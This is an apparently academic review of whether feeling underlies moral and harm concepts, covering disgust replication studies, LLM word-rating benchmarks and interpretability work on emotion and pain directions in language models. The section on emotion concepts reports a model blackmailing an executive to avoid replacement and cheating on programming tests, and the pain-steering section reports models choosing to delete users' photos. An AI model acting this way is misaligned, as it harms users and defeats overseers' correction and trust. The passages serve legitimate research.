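Another group of experiments tests whether bodily feeling affects what people call wrong. Most of them use disgust, and *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) explains why. People usually get angry because they think someone has done something wrong, so anger already contains a moral judgment. But a rotten smell disgusts people even when nobody is to blame, so experimenters can cause disgust without suggesting that anyone did wrong. A link between disgust and condemnation would also fit the idea that people understand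 wrongdoing in terms of dirt.

Landy and Goodwin distinguish three claims about disgust. Wrongdoing might cause disgust, disgust might make people judge wrongdoing more harshly, and disgust alone might make a harmless act seem wrong. They find fairly good evidence for the first claim, but only the other two would mean that disgust affects moral judgment.

In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported evidence that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, water or fruit punch, then asked them to rate how wrong certain acts were, such as taking bribes, shoplifting and eating one's own dead dog. Those who had the bitter drink judged the acts far more harshly than those who had water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22).

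Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. The drink certainly disgusted them, since they rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness. But it hardly affected their moral judgments:

| Drink | Average wrongness rating, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Bitter | 70.7 |
| Water | 68.9 |
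| Fruit punch | 71.3 |

In one analysis, the difference in ratings between the bitter drink and water was statistically reliable. But the punch, which was not disgusting, produced ratings at least as high as the bitter drink did, so disgust doesn't explain the difference well. The ratings of the six acts were only loosely related, which makes small effects harder to find, but the results still rule out an effect nearly as large as the original.

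Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis combined 50 experiments that induced disgust. On average, disgust made moral judgments slightly harsher (d = 0.11). However, studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, which inflates such averages. Correcting for this bias reduced the effect to −0.01.

A well-known experiment on language and movement has also failed to replicate. The psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002 that people judging whether a sentence made sense answered faster when they had to move their hand in the direction the sentence described. For example, people who read "close the drawer" answered faster by moving a hand away from the body than towards it. This action-sentence compatibility effect seemed to show that people use their motor systems to understand language. In 2022, Richard Morey and colleagues, including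 Glenberg and Kaschak, published an attempt to reproduce one version of the effect in 18 laboratories. None of the laboratories found it reliably, and the combined estimate was close to zero. Other evidence that people understand words through movement may still be good, but this experiment no longer supports that idea.

The disgust results are also limited, because the experiments test only whether an unrelated feeling changes moral judgment. The taste of a herbal drink has nothing to do with whether a politician should take bribes, and a sensible person would try to ignore it. The results show that people are good at ignoring the taste, or that it never interfered. They do not show whether people would judge bribery the same way if bribery itself stopped bothering them. Testing that would require removing the feeling that the act causes, as the painkiller studies do for pain, and a drink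 cannot do that.

### Refusing an unfair offer

Researchers have studied fairness and bodily feeling with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who wanted only money would accept £1 out of £10, but many people refuse such offers, even when they will never play with the same person again.

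In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, Dunn, Evans and colleagues (2012) had 51 people respond to 20 offers from a pot of £10. Half the offers were for £5 and the rest for between £1 and £3. The researchers recorded the players' heart rates and how much their fingers sweated, which increases with bodily arousal. To measure interoception, they asked the players to count their own heartbeats unaided and compared the counts with a recording.

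Players sweated more at offers they went on to reject than at offers they accepted, but their heart rates did not differ. Among players who were good at counting their heartbeats, those whose sweating differed more between the two kinds of offer rejected more offers. This link did not appear among the other players or across the whole group. Dunn and colleagues argue that the body is therefore probably part of what causes people to reject offers. If sweating were only a by-product of a decision made in the brain, it should not matter how well people can sense their own bodies.

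This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because nobody changed what the players' bodies were doing. In people who count their heartbeats well, the brain and body may be more closely connected, so one reaction in the brain produces both the sweat and the refusal. The key analysis also included only 38 people. A smaller study, *Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?*, found no relationship between heartbeat detection and how often people accepted unfair offers when they played normally.

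People who counted their heartbeats badly rejected as many offers as those who counted well, so players do not need an accurate sense of the body to turn down an unfair offer. They may need it even less to recognise one, although those who counted better rated the unfair offers as somewhat more unfair. Players also rated a low offer as less fair when they believed a person had made it than when they believed a computer had generated it at random. Their sweating did not differ between the two, so it apparently did not reflect who had made the offer.

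The game also tests only how people react when their own share is too small.

### Learning a concept and using it

These experiments suggest that bodily feeling affects how much people mind someone else's pain, and perhaps how much they do about it, more than it affects which acts they call wrong. But the evidence for this contrast comes from very different experiments. The pain studies weakened a feeling that was relevant to the case, while the disgust studies added an irrelevant one. None of the pain studies measured whether volunteers thought giving the shocks was wrong. The volunteers in the 2015 experiments also changed their estimate of the woman's pain, so the effect was not limited to how much they cared about her. In a better test, researchers would give people a placebo painkiller, ask them how much someone else is suffering and whether it is wrong to treat that person this way,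 and then offer them a chance to stop it.

The pain experiments also provide little evidence about how people extend a concept to new cases. The volunteers had felt the same kind of shock shortly before, and the colour of the arrow indicated which shocks were painful. They had to judge how bad a familiar event was for someone else, which is much easier than recognising that a harmless-looking mat might frighten a confused woman in the dark.

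Even a much better experiment of this kind could not show what people need to acquire a concept. Suppose someone learned to add by counting on her fingers, and twenty years later an injection numbed her hands. She could still add, but that would not show that her fingers had been useless when she was learning. And if the numbness distracted her from a sum, that would not mean everyone needs fingers to learn to add.

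The volunteers in Vienna were mostly in their twenties and had felt pain all their lives. The placebo only reduced their pain, and they could remember what it felt like before the pill. *Endogenous opioid receptor system mediates costly altruism in the human brain* mentions evidence that long-term opioid users rate other people's pain lower, but they too learned what pain is before they started. To test what that learning requires, researchers would have to change what children feel for years, which would be unethical.

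## How closely models' concepts match people's

If language models feel nothing, they have learned to use words like "pain" and "unfair" without help from feeling, which makes them a rough substitute for a child who has grown up without feelings. Researchers can ask them questions that psychologists have already put to thousands of people. A model that answers as people do has at least some of the same knowledge, but different answers may mean either that the model lacks something or that the way it answers questions affects the results.

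### Rating thousands of words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two large surveys. In one, 829 people rated how pleasant, exciting and easy to picture words were, among other qualities. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word names through six senses, including interoception, and through movements of five parts of the body.

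Xu and colleagues tested early versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, which their makers have since replaced. When asked how strongly they experienced something, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead. This turned the task into predicting what people say about their bodies.

The researchers measured how similar one person's ratings were to another's, then checked whether each model's ratings were less similar to a person's than that. Four models and 18 qualities gave 72 comparisons:

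| Qualities | Comparisons in which the model was no less similar to a person than people were to each other |
|---|---|
| Seven that name no sense or movement, such as pleasantness | 16 of 28 |
| Six senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement of five parts of the body | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six of the successes on senses and movement, and it also matched people on all seven of the other qualities.

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because individuals disagree a good deal. Suppose two people's ratings typically have a correlation of 0.49, and each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with random quirks of their own. A model that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of √0.49 = 0.7 with each person, higher than people have with each other. A model whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.7 with the shared opinion would have a correlation of 0.7 ×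 0.7 = 0.49 with each person, the same as another person would. GPT-4's pleasantness ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings, well above 0.7.

Pleasantness is also the quality closest to judging that something is good or bad for someone, so the models did well on a part of meaning that one might expect a mind without feelings to miss. Even on interoception, GPT-4 was nearly as similar to a person as people were to each other (d = 0.11). GPT-3.5 was far less similar (d = 1.84), although neither model has a body.

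The models matched people least closely on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations, and the ratings are consistent with both. Writers may too rarely mention which parts of the body people use to do things, or people may have to move to learn this.

### Listing what comes to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models a more open task than a rating scale, which specifies the quality to think about. They asked each model for four associations, situations or properties that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave the example of "sympathy", for which one might write "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another language model then sorted the answers into things people can sense (such as a hug), social associations (friends), inner states (joy) and purely verbal associations (sun). The human answers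 used for comparison came from an earlier German study in which ten people responded to each word, so each model also did the task ten times.

People named inner states and emotions more than twice as often as three of the leading models of early 2026, which relied much more on verbal associations:

| | Inner states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people: lists | Correlation with people: direct ratings |
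|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) | 0.87 (ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The correlations for lists show whether a model names feelings, sights or other people for the same words as humans do. If people mention feelings for "guilt" and sights for "carnival", a model that did the reverse would have the right totals, but its answers would not correlate with people's. The ceiling is an estimate of how closely the answers of two separate groups of people would agree.

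No model came near it. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375, and pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the figure only to 0.39. Larger models did not do reliably better. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored 0.27 and the largest scored 0.20. The models' lists also resembled one another much more than they resembled people's, even when the models came from different companies.

Chlapanis and colleagues found the same thing in a second experiment, where the task was to give five clues that would help a partner guess a word. On 235 abstract words, the best model reached 0.37, compared with a human ceiling of 0.92.

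These ceilings are probably too high for a fair comparison, because they come from people in the same study, whose answers the same coders sorted. In the first experiment, the models answered in English a task that the human participants had done in German. The language model that sorted the models' answers agreed with human coders only 67% of the time, about as often as two human coders agreed with each other (69%). A new group of English speakers would therefore probably also fall short of 0.97. But inconsistent sorting is unlikely to explain a drop to 0.3, because it would also have made the models' lists less alike.

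### Different concepts or different habits

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 dimensions than when asked to list what came to mind. The dimensions included emotion, morality, colour and sound. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.76 on the ratings, with a ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling for rating and 32% for listing.

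One explanation is that models have learned how abstract words relate to feelings but rarely mention feelings in their answers. Companies train chatbots to give informative answers, and "joy" is not a very informative answer to a question about sympathy. This training seems to contribute. Before it, Qwen3 8B's answers had a correlation of 0.45 with people's and named inner states 22.5% of the time. After it, with the same prompt, the correlation was 0.36 and the rate was 17.6%. Instructions can reverse a little of the effect. When the researchers asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6's correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34, though GPT-5.4's hardly changed.

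The results for concrete nouns also suggest that some of the gap comes from how models habitually choose what to put in a list. In the clue-giving experiment, the best model scored 0.53 on these nouns, against a ceiling of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues emphasise that this is higher than the score for abstract words and conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But the score for concrete nouns is still far below the ceiling, and few people would conclude from it that the models lack the concept of a dog.

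The models' internal activity also provides some evidence. In two small versions of Gemma 3, the researchers examined this activity just before the model listed properties, looking for patterns that followed people's ratings of words. For most dimensions, the best pattern had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. Picking the best of many candidates inflates these correlations, but the information seems to be present when the model makes its list. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for inner states in the smaller model, the share of inner states in its lists rose by 9.4 percentage points.

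A simple habit of mentioning feelings less often cannot fully explain the difference. A model that mentioned them half as often as people do for each word would still correlate perfectly with people. The models' habits would have to vary from word to word in a way that people's do not. Longer lists also helped little, as inner states never exceeded 17% when the three models in the table gave 12 properties instead of four. Asking the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing made their lists less like people's.

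So the models probably have most of the knowledge but do not draw on it as people do. That could still cause mistakes in new cases, where nobody tells the model which quality to consider. A model might well say that the itching mat would frighten a confused woman in the dark if asked that directly. But if asked only about a new mat for the bedroom, it might discuss hygiene, tripping and the rules on restraint without mentioning fear. This is speculation, since listing four words is very different from thinking a case through, and current models can write pages of reasoning before they answer.

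Even if the gap does cause mistakes, it is weak evidence that models need a body. The chatbot version of Qwen3 8B resembled people less than another version did, although neither has a body.

### What training on images adds

If models lack sensory knowledge because they learn from text, training them on images should help. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, while their successors, GPT-4 and Gemini, were trained on images as well. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether the newer models improved most on qualities connected with sight. They measured that connection by correlating people's ratings of each quality with their ratings of how strongly they experience a word by sight. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy a word is to picture and 0.01 for taste.

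The strength of this connection accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The benefit seemed to extend to touch, perhaps because people can often see whether something is rough or soft. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI has not published, so images may not be the only cause of its gains.

The case for training on images looks weaker with newer models. In the study by Chlapanis and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, which was trained without images, gave ratings of colour, taste, touch, shape and sound that had an average correlation of 0.81 with people's. This shows that a model can predict people's sensory ratings quite well from text alone. The version with vision, Qwen3-VL 8B, had an average correlation of 0.30 and also scored 0.10 lower at listing properties. The two versions may differ in more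 than vision, so the comparison does not show that images do harm.

Models still tend to match people less well on movement, but results vary widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of how strongly words relate to one's own movement correlated with people's at only 0.12, while those of the much smaller Gemma 3 12B correlated at 0.69. If having no limbs were the main problem, both models should have done badly. They may have interpreted the question differently.

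### Emotional words and pictures

Some tests cover only emotion. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had five models rate words and photographs that large groups of people had already rated. GPT-4o's ratings were usually the closest to people's. Its ratings of words for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89 to 0.93. For one set of photographs, the correlations were 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for arousal, which means how exciting or calming something is.

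Models and people agreed least on arousal, but this may not be because models lack bodies, since people also disagree with each other about it. In the study by Xu and colleagues, all four models matched an individual person more closely on arousal than people matched each other.

Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times, as if it were 20 participants, and found that its answers varied much less than people's. A model that reliably gives the average reaction will be wrong about anyone who reacts unusually. For example, the resident might be terrified of an itchy mat that many people would barely notice.

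The researchers also left out any item that a model's content filter blocked. If the filters blocked the most disturbing photographs, the test excluded the cases where a concept of harm matters most.

Raters in these studies judged how pleasant or frightening a word or photograph was, not how much someone in it was suffering. So none of the studies is equivalent to the filmed-injury test, in which people born without pain gave lower and less consistent ratings when they could neither see nor hear the victim's reaction. A machine version of that test would show a model a door closing on a finger, with no face, cry or caption, and ask how much it hurt. A version for text-only models could give the door's weight and speed and the finger's position, without words such as "trapped" or "crushed" that indicate how bad the injury is. Researchers could then see whether the model's ratings resembled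 those of people born without pain or those of people who have hurt their own fingers.

### Figures made of dots

A model might fail the filmed version only because it could not follow the film. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested how well models understand human movement from point-light displays, which show people only as moving dots on the main joints. An earlier model had mistaken this kind of display for a constellation. Each of the 228 clips showed one or two people, and six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had to pick the right description from three.

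The models chose the right action for between 26% and 41% of the clips, where guessing would have given 33%. People got about 93% right, although only two people took the test. Comforting and violence, which one would most want a care robot to tell apart, were among the five interactions the models recognised least often, but the test contained very few examples of them.

Kadambi and colleagues suggest that people recognise such figures partly through experience of moving their own bodies, which the models lack. They also mention that newborns are sensitive to these displays. Newborns have kicked and stretched but never walked, danced or shaken hands, so at least the basic ability to notice a moving body does not depend on having performed the same actions.

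Programs without bodies can do related tasks. *Classifying daily activities needs posture, reconstructing them needs motion* (2026) reports that posture at a single moment is enough to classify everyday activities accurately. *GenMatter* (2026) describes a program that groups moving dots into objects. When 150 people judged whether two dots belonged to the same object, the program's answers accounted for 86% of the variation in theirs. Both results suggest that better processing of dots and motion could solve much of the problem, though neither shows that a program understands what a dancer is doing.

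The multimodal models also received very little visual information. They saw eight consecutive frames from each clip, each 128 pixels square, which at ordinary frame rates cover about a third of a second. Such models also have trouble with motion that doesn't involve bodies. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested whether eight models could identify which of six ways a camera was moving. People were right 98% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 24% of the time, and half the models did no better than guessing. Recognising a camera's movement doesn't require first-hand experience of moving that way, so a lack of such experience doesn't explain the models' poor results on this task.

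No published test seems to show whether newer models recognise point-light figures, and related tests give mixed results. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local details into a whole, as a viewer must do to see a figure in the dots. GPT-4o scored 21.6%, GPT-5.1 scored 22.3%, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored only 15.6%. Newer models do better with full pictures of people. *HumanScore* (2026) rates 13 video generators on how plausibly the people in their videos move. Scores from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the generators similarly to the benchmark's own scores, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.80.

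Judging how well a particular person moves is harder. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) tested models on videos of 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people. With carefully chosen prompts, the models could identify broad activities from a few frames, but they could not reliably predict how impaired the stroke survivors were. A model with this weakness might detect that the resident is sitting on her bed but not that she keeps starting to stand and then pulling her feet back. It would then misjudge the mat even if its concept of harm were good.

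### From matching ratings to judging new cases

A model's pain ratings could correlate almost perfectly with people's and still be wrong about how much others suffer. Suppose people rate the pain of five injuries as 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10, and a model rates them as 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, because the model's ratings rise by the same amounts as people's, but the model underestimates every injury by two points. Health workers also underestimate patients' pain, and a study that reported only correlations would miss this error in both models and health workers.

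A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's overall and still be badly wrong for a few words. GPT-4's correlation of 0.93 on pleasantness leaves about 14% of the variation in people's ratings unexplained (1 − 0.93² ≈ 0.14). That could reflect small errors on thousands of words or large errors on a few. If a model badly misjudged only ten of the 4,442 words, the correlation would barely change, even if "restraint" and "neglect" were among them.

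More importantly, ratings of familiar words cannot show what a model would do where familiar signs of harm are missing. One model might count something as harmful only if it injures people or causes them severe pain, while another might also count anything that stops them from living as they want. The two would give similar ratings to "burn", "fracture", "massage" and "picnic", but they would disagree about the mat, which keeps the resident in bed while causing no injury and little pain.

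A model also gets the most help from its training text when a word is familiar. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A model rating "pain" can draw on a vast number of sentences about pain, some of which explicitly describe how bad it is. The training text may also include the published surveys. A model has much less text to draw on for a case as unusual as the mat.

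A better test would use new cases in pairs that differ in a single fact. Suppose another resident has lost most of the feeling in her feet and asks for the same mat because she enjoys noticing the itch. The mat, the itch and the bedroom are the same, but most people would no longer call the mat harmful. A model that had merely linked itching with harm would give the same answer in both cases. Changing the colour of the mat should make no difference. With enough such pairs, researchers could find out which facts a model's judgments depend on and whether people's judgments depend on the same ones.

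## Representations of pain and emotion inside language models

Two models could both classify the itching mat as harmful, one because it might represent the resident's fear and the other only because it associates dementia and bedrooms with rules on restraint. Their answers could be identical, so researchers also examine the numbers a model computes as it reads.

### Finding a direction and adding it back

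A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space.

To find a direction for pain, researchers record the activations while the model reads sentences about pain and sentences about other things, then subtract one average from the other:

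direction = average for pain sentences − average for other sentences

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the pain sentences average (5, 2) and the others average (1, 3), the direction is the difference, (4, −1). To score a new sentence, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A sentence with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 4 + 2 × (−1) = 10, while one with (1, 2) scores 2, so the first looks more like a sentence about pain. The two sets of sentences may also differ in irrelevant ways, such as style, so researchers find the main ways activations vary among sentences unrelated to pain and remove those from the direction.

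A high score shows only that information about pain is present. Researchers test whether this information affects what the model does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding half of the direction (4, −1) to the activations (3, 2) gives (5, 1.5). If steering changes the output in a way that adding random directions of the same size does not, the model's later calculations are sensitive to that direction in particular.

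Steering does not show that the model normally relies on the direction. Injecting a person with adrenaline makes their heart race, but that doesn't explain why it was racing yesterday. Steering also can't show that the model feels anything. Results also depend on choices such as how strongly to steer. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that concepts are steerable. Larger models had appeared more steerable, but this trend disappeared once the researchers chose the steering strength using separate data.

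### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions.

To check that the directions responded to meaning and not just emotional words, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who says he has taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. In another version, the user says he feels great because all his pain has gone, and he asks for more. The "terrified" direction was more active in the later layers when he had taken 8,000 mg than when he had taken 1,000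 mg, although he sounded equally cheerful.

This is harm without pain, like the confinement the mat causes. The model's activations reflected the danger even though the person in danger felt fine. But people have written a great deal about paracetamol overdoses, so the example does not show whether the activations would reflect a danger nobody has described.

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity the model had chosen half the time over another would be chosen about 77% of the time.

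Steering affected serious misconduct too. In one test, the model handled email for a fictional company and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the developer's summary of the research, reports that an early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. Goldenberg and Gross's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives rates of 72% and 0% after steering in opposite directions. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. When the model could not pass a set of programming tests honestly, strengthening "desperate" made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed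 calm and methodical.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these results do not imply that the model experiences emotions. The directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that point, whether the user's, a story character's or the assistant's, and they do not record a lasting mood. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar steering effects in models with as few as 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

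The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the directions are closer to knowledge about emotions than to emotions. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows, her decisions speed up, and the change lasts for a while. They see no such reorganisation in the model. But they do not think emotion requires a body of any particular kind, because a group of people can be collectively afraid without sharing a body. Their objection also does not affect the blackmail result, because a model that blackmails more when its representation of desperation is stronger is dangerous whether or not it has an emotion.

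### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, searched for a direction specific to pain in 25 openly available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Half of their 200 main sentences described physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure. The other half described fear, anger, disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations, or neutral facts.

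The researchers tested the direction on sentences they had not used to compute it. When they compared a sentence about pain with one about something else, the pain sentence scored higher 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Sentences about injuries that the injured person could not feel scored well below sentences about pain, but above sentences without injuries. The direction therefore tracks felt pain more than bodily damage. It was about as clear in models trained only to predict text as in chatbots, so a model can learn it from text alone.

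The measured similarity between pain and fear depends on how their directions are calculated. With the original method, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear, close to unrelated, and 0.38 with sadness. But that method subtracts sentences about fear when it computes the pain direction, which pushes pain and fear apart. When Tagliabue and colleagues compared both with neutral sentences only, the similarity was 0.58. Pain and fear share a good deal, as one would expect of two unpleasant states, and a smaller part is specific to pain.

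The researchers then scored 420 short conversations for pain, in standard deviations from each model's average. Conversations in which the user harmed the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work, averaged +0.43. Those in which the user was suffering averaged −0.60, lower than neutral conversations, which averaged −0.35. Conversations in which the user had a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest. The fear and negative-emotion directions did respond to users' suffering, so the models did detect it. Threats to shut the model down scored much higher on fear than on pain, which suggests that the models distinguish a threat from a present harm.

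The direction may represent the pain of whoever is about to reply, rather than the model's own pain. The gap between the two kinds of conversation remained when the researchers swapped the speakers' roles, and when they told the model it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot.

The conversations also differed in content, with insults in some and kidney stones in others. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, made a closer comparison by aiming the same 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker or the user. In the largest of three models, harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in 15 of 64 layers, all early or in the middle. In the two smaller models, it did so in 6 of 28 and 3 of 32 layers. In the late layers of all three, harm to other people scored higher. Twenty sentences is a small sample, but the result suggests that the direction does not represent only harm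 to oneself. A direction that also responds to harm to others would be more useful to a model that has to judge harm to a resident.

### Steering towards pain

Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction while models completed neutral passages such as "I put the receipts in the drawer. I feel:". At low strengths the models wrote about being trapped or suffocating, and at higher strengths about being worthless, unloved and a failure, but they hardly ever mentioned bodily pain.

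The researchers also had steered models choose between two buttons. They first trained the models to stop answering every question about their states with a denial that AI has feelings. The table gives the share of choices in which the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, chose the first option:

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
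| Delete the user's photos, or flip a switch that does nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete itself, or turn on a desk lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Send a false answer, or send an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so it had not simply broken down. Ferrara repeated the choice between the photos and the lamp and got similar results, with deletion rates of 80% to 83% under pain and 16% to 29% under sadness.

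It is much less clear that steering made the model prefer harm. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both when asked which button would be better to press and when asked which would be worse. Steering might make it more likely to choose whichever option describes something painful, regardless of the question. The order of the buttons can also affect its choice. In one of Ferrara's tests, the steered model deleted the user's files 67% of the time when that option came first and 9% when it came second.

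Steering at half the original strength barely changed most choices. In 140 conversations where users were hostile and the direction became active without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed the direction, the replies of 24 of the 25 models stayed essentially the same, but the models had shown little distress beforehand, so there was little to remove. The experiments do not show that the direction causes harmful behaviour in ordinary use.

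### What pain does for an animal

In animals, pain protects the body. An animal pulls away from what hurts it, guards the injury and learns to avoid the cause. The children in Pakistan who could not feel pain lacked this protection. Pain also motivates animals to seek relief. Tagliabue and colleagues cite experiments in which lame chickens chose a painkiller and arthritic rats dosed themselves with an opiate.

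The steered models did not behave this way. When one button relieved the model's pain with no downside and the other did nothing, the 32-billion-parameter model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. A button that deleted the photos was chosen at least as often when it offered no relief as when it did. The steered model also usually chose deleting itself over turning on a lamp, whereas pain helps keep animals alive.

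Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction might correspond to passive coping, in which animals that cannot escape pain stop trying, even when a way out appears. This would fit the models' talk of worthlessness and their weak interest in relief. But the model deleted the photos 75% of the time instead of choosing the switch that did nothing, which was the closest it could come to giving up.

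A more general direction produced something closer to avoidance. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) computed this direction from passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. A model first wrote, without steering, about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then had it reread the text, adding the direction only during the parts about one zone, and switched the direction off before asking the model to choose a zone to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so the effect could only have come through the model's stored calculations. In five of the seven models, the good direction made the model clearly more likely to choose the steered zone, and the bad direction made it less likely.

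One of these models, OLMo-2-32B, also had a tool for resetting its internal state. It removed the bad direction more often than random ones, but it did not tend to add the good direction to itself. When Tagliabue and colleagues tried the same tool with the pain direction, the model used it on 2% to 5% of turns, less often than with random directions.

The link between the hidden state and the choice was nearly absent in OLMo before its later training. It emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Reward and punishment connect feelings to behaviour in animals, and this training made a similar connection in a system without a body.

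But the resemblance to animal learning is limited. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, so the model seems to have treated the badness as a property of the zone rather than as something that had happened to the model itself. The experiment also doesn't change the model's parameters, so the avoidance ends with the conversation, whereas a child who burns her hand on a stove may avoid it for years.

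### A state the models do not report

People whose pain is strong enough to change their choices can usually say that they are in pain. Ferrara tested whether models could do the same. He activated the pain direction in two versions of Qwen and one of Llama, another openly available model, while they worked on neutral tasks, and then asked them what had changed. They could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotion in it, or nothing.

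The largest model never named pain in 2,880 trials. The smaller ones almost never did, and no more often than guessing from their own altered text would explain. Ferrara also tried keeping the direction active throughout, instead of stopping the steering before the question, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used. The models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. Training them to stop denying that they had feelings did not help much either. It made the smaller Qwen report a pattern with no emotional character, even when Ferrara had added nothing.

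The activations just before the answer still contained the information, and a simple classifier that read them could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. With extra training, the models named the injected state correctly every time on new tasks. However, this training did not give them a general ability to describe their states. After learning to report pain and several other states, but not sadness, the smaller Qwen reported sadness as pain in every trial.

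People with pain asymbolia report pain that hardly bothers them. Steered models show almost the reverse, since a state they do not report changes their behavior. The fact that they do not report it is not evidence that they feel nothing, but a model that has learned to answer "pain" may only have learned a label for a pattern of numbers.

### How much word associations can explain

Some of the evidence has a simpler explanation. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated several of these analyses with static word vectors, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence, as it does in vectors built from word counts. Averaging the word vectors in a sentence ignores word order, so "The nurse hurt the resident" and "the resident hurt the nurse" have the same average.

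Even so, a pain direction computed from these averages gave the pain sentence the higher score 85% to 88% of the time. Barenholtz also tested stories about 12 emotions which, following Sofroniew and colleagues' rule, could not name the emotion or use a direct synonym. The averages identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. A story about grief needs words such as "funeral" and "empty chair", which indicate the emotion without naming it.

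Being able to read pain or an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything like that state. The low scores for users' physical pain are also weak evidence that models lack something a body would supply, because Tagliabue and colleagues found that users' physical pain also scored at or near the bottom with static vectors.

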